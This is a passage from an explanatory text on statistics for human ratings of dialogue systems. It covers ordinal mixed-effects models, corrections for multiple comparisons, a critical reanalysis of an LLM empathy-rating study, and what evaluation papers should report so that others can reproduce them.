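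An *ordinal mixed-effects model* avoids assuming equal steps. It supposes that each worker has a continuous impression of a reply and that four thresholds divide those impressions into the five scores:

P(score ≤ c) = Φ(threshold *c* − system − worker − story)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The terms for system, worker and story shift the impression up or down. If the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an average worker gives an average system a 4 or 5 about 31% of the time, and a system that is 0.5 better a 4 or 5 50% of the time. If Tom is 0.5 stricter than average, he gives the better system a 4 or 5 only about 31% of the time. The model attributes this drop to Tom because it is also fitted to his other ratings. Researchers can add terms for each worker's taste in systems, as Steen and Markert did.

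Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, compared this ordinal model with the linear mixed-effects model that Card and colleagues had recommended, which accounts for workers and texts but treats the scores as evenly spaced. In simulated studies, the ordinal model detected real differences more often at every effect size. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the linear model did with 100. The comparison somewhat favoured the ordinal model, because Howcroft and Rieser had generated the ratings with an ordinal model, and real workers' impressions may not follow the bell curve that model assumes.

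Ordinal models have become common in research that collects ratings of words. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) argue for them in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*. *CzeLex*, a collection of ratings for 9,601 Czech words, follows that advice but also reports ordinary averages. Most readers can't easily interpret the scale of the model's estimates, so papers on dialogue systems should also give each system's average rating and the share of its ratings at each point. If the averages and the model rank the systems differently, the shares will usually show why.

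### Many comparisons at once

The main results table from 2019 covers sixteen systems and three questions, which gives 120 pairs of systems per question and 360 possible comparisons in total. If all the systems were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce about 18 "significant" differences.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 360 would need a p-value below about 0.00014. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real differences. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method allows some false findings but is designed to keep them to about 5% of the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th one with 0.05 × *k* divided by the number of tests. Every result up to the largest *k* that passes counts as significant. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, uses this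 method. Steen and Markert used Tukey's adjustment, which suits comparisons of every system with every other.

Researchers can also make fewer comparisons. If a study is meant to test whether a new system shows more understanding than an older one, that is its one main comparison, and researchers can label the rest "exploratory".

### A thousand raters

*Are Large Language Models More Empathetic than Humans?* (Welivita and Pu, 2024) is one of the larger studies of this kind. It compared human Listeners' replies to 2,000 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues, spread over its 32 emotions, with replies from four language models that newer ones have long since surpassed. The study recruited 1,000 people on Prolific in five groups of 200, and each group rated replies from only one source. Each person rated the empathy of ten replies as "Bad", "Okay" or "Good", without knowing who or what had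 written them.

The three-point scale was chosen after a pilot in which 100 people rated replies on both a three-point and a five-point scale. Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.28 with three points and 0.18 with five. Both figures are low, so the pilot is weak evidence against five-point scales.

| Who replied | Bad | Okay | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 28% | 65% |
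| LLaMA-2 | 9% | 30% | 61% |
| Mixtral | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 12% | 34% | 54% |

Welivita and Pu report that GPT-4's replies received about 31% more "Good" ratings than human replies did (65% compared with 49%). Every model received fewer "Bad" and more "Good" ratings than the human replies, so the models' average ratings would be higher however the three points on the scale were spaced.

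The models' prompt, however, contained the same explanation of empathy that the raters read in their tutorial, so the models were writing to the raters' criteria. The human Listeners never saw this explanation. The models' replies were also longer, averaging 35 to 61 words and punctuation marks, against 28 for the Listeners' replies.

Because each person rated only one source, nobody judged a decent reply harshly for coming just after an excellent one, and other researchers can add a new model by recruiting 200 more people. But differences in raters' strictness no longer cancel, so the design effect matters most in this case. Welivita and Pu used chi-square tests, which treat all 2,000 ratings of a source as independent. A rough correction divides the test statistic by the design effect. If *r* were 0.2, the statistic for GPT-4's lead over people would fall from 96.8 to about 35, still far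 above the 3.84 needed for significance. Gemini's would fall from 8.85 to about 3.2, which is not significant. The value of *r* is an assumption, but Gemini's lead would lose significance at any value above about 0.15.

They also compared each model with people on each of the 32 emotions. For "Good" ratings alone, 28 of the 128 tests were significant at the 5% level, all in the models' favour. Chance would produce about six, so most of the 28 are probably real, but it is hard to say which. Only four would remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method: GPT-4 for "apprehensive", "impressed" and "surprised", and Mixtral for "proud". Under Bonferroni, only GPT-4 for "apprehensive" would remain. The study was large for its main question, but it had only about 60 replies per source for each emotion, which is small for these comparisons.

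All four models are compared with the same human replies, so their results are not independent. For "anxious", all four scored significantly higher than people, but a single batch of human replies that happened to be weak, or unusually strict raters, could have produced all four results.

Scores for models added later may not be comparable with the original scores. In *CheerBots*, human replies from the same dataset scored about three quarters of a point lower than they had in 2019. A researcher who adds a model should therefore have the new raters also score some of the old human replies, to check whether rating standards have changed.

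### What another researcher would need

Suppose a paper on Dana's system reports that "three workers rated each of 100 replies". Readers can't tell whether three people rated everything or 300 people gave one rating each. If it was three people, the result might depend on their tastes. Steen and Markert found that only 26 of 95 human evaluations of summaries fully described who had rated what. Among the 49 that used crowd workers, only 6 did. In Card and colleagues' sample, 34% of the experiments with rating scales left out the number of ratings per text, and 28% left out the number of workers.

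Such gaps make studies much harder to repeat. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, cites two 2023 papers in which Anya Belz and colleagues examined whether human evaluations in language technology could be reproduced. One title lists the obstacles as "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws". The ReproHum project, in which many partner laboratories repeat published human evaluations, aims to identify poor practices and record whether reproducibility improves, according to *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), a report on one of its repeat studies. A laboratory may need more than the published paper to repeat an evaluation. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which repeated an evaluation of a program that detects translation errors, thanks the original researchers for their help.

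Mousavi and colleagues published a checklist for evaluations of single responses, which covers most of what a second laboratory would need:

- **The task:** whether raters scored responses or whole dialogues, the definition of each quality, the exact questions and the answer format.
- **The raters:** how the researchers recruited, tested and rejected them, how many took part, and their demographics.
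- **The work:** how many responses they rated, how many ratings each response got, how many each person gave, how long it took, and the pay and platform.
- **The agreement:** its level and the measure used.

Because clustering and repeated testing affect the analysis, a paper should also state how the researchers assigned systems and stories to workers, which ratings they removed and by what rule, how they chose the sample size, and how many comparisons they made, including those that found no significant difference. The researchers should publish the exact replies and the screen that workers saw, because a repeat with newly generated replies would test different material.

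The most useful thing to release is a file with one row per rating, listing the worker's anonymous code, the system, the story, the order in which the worker saw the reply, and the score. With that file, anyone can calculate the design effect, fit an ordinal model or apply a stricter correction, even if the original researchers did not. Card and colleagues also ask for the raw data and the analysis code.

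A repeat of the 2019 study would use different workers, so its averages would probably differ. A fairer test is whether the gaps between systems have the same direction and roughly the same size. A repeat with 100 ratings per system would almost certainly find the same winner between the systems that scored 3.06 and 3.71. It could easily reverse the order of the systems that scored 3.93 and 4.03, and that wouldn't mean the study had failed to reproduce.
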